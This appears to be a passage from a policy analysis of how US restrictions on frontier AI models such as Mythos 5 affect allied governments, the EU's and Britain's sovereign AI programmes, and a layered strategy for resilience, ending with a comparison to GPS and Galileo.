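The EU took longer to get access, which came through a different agency, ENISA. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) adds that the talks took five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The talks must have begun around April, so the June order can explain only part of the wait. By the time ENISA had Mythos 5, Anthropic had already released the model's successor to American organisations.

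| Model | Ordinary foreign users | Allied government testers | Foreign defenders of infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Everyone Anthropic serves, since 1 July | Britain, before launch | Available with filters |
| Mythos 5 | None | Britain, apparently by July; ENISA, by September | Still waiting on 30 June |
| Mythos 5.1 | None | Not Britain before release | None at launch on 1 September |

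Anthropic said in September that it was working with the US government to give more foreign partners access to Mythos 5.1 "as quickly as possible", but it does not seem to have published a list of the partners admitted. The UAE's experience shows that access to US chips does not guarantee access to US models. Washington exempted the UAE government from chip licence requirements in July, but when Mythos 5.1 launched, the technology site tbreak could not confirm that anyone in the UAE would get the model.

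Access for everyday government use has recovered most fully, and access for testing has recovered for a few governments that have something to contribute. Foreign defenders have the weakest formal position, although the stated purpose of the trusted partner scheme was to protect systems.

### The American case for choosing partners one by one

US and European governments run much of the same software. If a Spanish ministry uses Mythos before US agencies have patched their systems, it may find flaws that also leave those agencies exposed. A spy inside the ministry's network could then learn about those flaws. Allies differ in how well they protect such secrets, which is an argument for assessing each one separately.

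The risk also grows with the number of users. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance a year of letting an intruder into its account or its findings. The chance of at least one intrusion a year is then about 5 per cent with five organisations and about 40 per cent with 50. The US government can reasonably want to see how the first few partners behave before admitting the rest, particularly if its intelligence agencies use the same flaws for espionage and would rather not have allies close them. American officials have not publicly cited espionage as a reason.

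Deciding country by country also lets Washington ask for something in return. Woodward and Rogoyski expect it to demand security commitments or limits on cooperation with China, and cite the UAE's terms as an example. Rivalry with China therefore affects allies' access, though more as a condition of access than as the reason for restricting the model. Deciding this way also avoids publishing a ranking of allies, which caused much offence when the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule put Poland and Israel in the middle tier.

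But governments cannot meet criteria they do not know. RUSI contrasts the American system, whose threshold for covered models is classified, with the EU's AI Act, whose published articles state when the European Commission may demand information or evaluate a model. Delay also puts Americans at risk, because attackers can use an unrepaired flaw in a European bank or software supplier to break into its American customers' systems.

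Woodward and Rogoyski propose agreeing in advance which allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders would keep a model when general access stops. Washington could still vet each one and exclude some countries. Such a list would probably have served American interests better in June than cutting off ENISA along with everyone else. The jailbreak that worried officials was in the public version of the model, and a vetted agency did not need it.

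### What allies are building for themselves

The European Commission has responded with a technological sovereignty package, announced at about the time of the June order. According to RUSI, the package includes an open-source strategy with "EU-grown" AI tools and a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to expand the infrastructure behind advanced models. The money comes largely from InvestAI, an earlier programme that aims to mobilise 200 billion euros. InvestAI would help build four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each.

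By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, a cluster of that size costs three to five billion dollars, so five would cost 15 to 25 billion. Together they would have up to 500,000 chips, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, a single American site, already has about 550,000. Europe would still import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's. The gigafactories could run models for many ministries and train good ones, but they would not enable Europe to match the leading American companies.

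Britain's plans are smaller. A group of companies that includes BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK is designing what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Woodward and Rogoyski describe what appears to be the same project, an open-weight model due in late 2026 that the group is training on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard-AI is too small to train a frontier model, since it draws about 5 megawatts of power and a leading company's training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The government has also committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 and £500 million to back British AI firms.

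Governments and research groups in poorer regions mostly want models that know their languages. RUSI lists Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in South-East Asia, UlizaLlama in Africa and Sarvam in India. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an open-weight model for a national language costs less than 10 million dollars. An adapted model may serve a clinic in Kisumu better than Fable 5 if Fable 5 handles Swahili poorly, but it will not find flaws in a power company's software as Mythos can. These models are also often built on foreign ones. UlizaLlama started from Meta's Llama, and some versions of SEA-LION are based on Qwen.

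Nearly all of these programmes predate the June order, so they are weak evidence that it pushed allies away. The Commission announced InvestAI in February 2025 and its plan for a cloud and AI act that April. Chile's president presented Latam-GPT in February 2026, and the trade press was writing about Britain's national model three days before the order. The order gave the programmes' supporters a better argument for funding. Showing that it did more would require evidence that budgets grew after June beyond what governments had already planned.

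Sovereign AI programmes also do little to reduce their owners' reliance on American technology. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a Center for a New American Security index in which about 70 per cent of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The UAE and Japan account for over two-thirds of the disclosed spending.

### A strategy in layers

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states should stop trying to match frontier models and instead arrange several partial protections, so that losing access to a model would weaken their defences but not remove them. The costs below are taken from their work.

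| Layer | Rough cost | What it protects against | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees of access | Concessions to Washington | A sudden cut-off | Changes of policy or president |
| Machines at home that can run models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Withdrawal of a foreign service | Supply of new chips |
| Stored open-weight models | Under 10 million dollars to adapt one | Loss of any one developer | Later versions |
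| Capacity shared with other states | Divided among members | Costs too high for one small state | Disputes among members |

The guarantees are the least certain layer. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies for those cut off. Britain has a closer intelligence relationship with Washington than almost any other country, yet in October it obtained only the reversal of a request. To the objection that the June order might be a one-off, Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked. The September request supports them in part. Washington restricted access again, but more gently, and after an ally complained it backed down sooner than a government set on using its leverage would have.

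Allies have leverage of their own. Nobody can produce the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. An agreement that tied these interests to continued model access would be harder to abandon than an informal assurance. It would also be hard to negotiate, because the Netherlands would be risking its most valuable company's sales to secure access for all of Europe.

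Running models domestically protects everyday government work well. A tax office does not need the newest model to draft letters, nor does much of cyber defence, such as sorting alerts or prioritising repairs. Even a small country can afford the chips to run Kimi K3. A June 2026 presidential memorandum similarly told US national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

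The fallback is much weaker for the hardest defensive work. The AI Security Institute measured an overall gap of four to seven months in hacking tests, but the gap varied widely between tasks. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in a piece of browser software into working attacks. The most serious kind of attack runs code of the attacker's choosing on the target. The best closed models achieved this on about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

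The testers had removed the closed models' safeguards, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer of Fable 5 could do. It is a fair guide for a power company with access to Mythos. Such a company might lose the ability to find the most dangerous flaws if it had to use Kimi K3 instead. The same limit applies to attackers who have only open-weight models, but not to those who obtain a better closed model by fraud or theft.

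The open-weight layer is also vulnerable to US policy. After reports in July that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta responded that defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. If Washington went ahead, an Italian ministry that rented Kimi K3 from an American cloud company as a fallback could lose both the fallback and its main model because of US government decisions. Keeping a copy of the weights on its own machines would avoid this, provided the ministry had practised switching to it, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend.

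Sharing helps most with testing and computing. Most countries can't afford an institute like AISI, but they can use its findings. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks* (2026), from Britain's technology ministry, describes one such partnership and a wider international network through which AISI shares its methods. But the partners then depend on AISI's access to models. If the US government keeps a model from AISI, Australia may also learn less about it.

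A government that follows this strategy would still be wise to spend on ordinary security first. The AI-run attacks known so far exploited unpatched systems and default passwords, and Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent fixing those almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent training a model.

### How far the comparison with GPS holds

Woodward and Rogoyski think the distrust that led Europe to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, is a bigger problem in AI because private companies own the models and owe duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government. A European ministry has to worry about a change of US president and about a developer raising its prices or going bankrupt.

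The comparison with Galileo explains motives well but is less useful as a forecast. Galileo began offering services in 2016, sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. Europe could move slowly because a position on a map does not go out of date, so a late system was still a full substitute. Frontier models are surpassed within months, so a late alternative would not be.

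The pattern of costs is also different. If a leading training run cost $1 billion in 2027 and costs kept growing 2.4 times a year, a run in 2030 would cost nearly $14 billion, and four annual runs from 2027 to 2030 would cost a total of about $23 billion. That is comparable to the price of a satellite system, but a run in 2031 would cost more than the previous four combined. Growth may slow, as Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge.

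Matching an older model is far cheaper than building one at the frontier. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so after two years a country would need only an eighth as much. This makes a sovereign model affordable for everyday work, but it also weakens the case for building one. Moonshot and Alibaba already give away models that are only months behind the frontier and that a country can copy onto its own machines, whereas Europe had no free, nearly equal substitute for GPS.

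In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed to make their GPS and Galileo signals compatible. Ordinary phones now use both at once, and Galileo has not split the world's navigation into rival systems. Allies' AI plans point to a similar outcome. A ministry that uses Fable 5 daily and keeps a stored copy of Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips at its own site has reduced its dependence on Washington, but it still buys from American companies and uses Chinese work.
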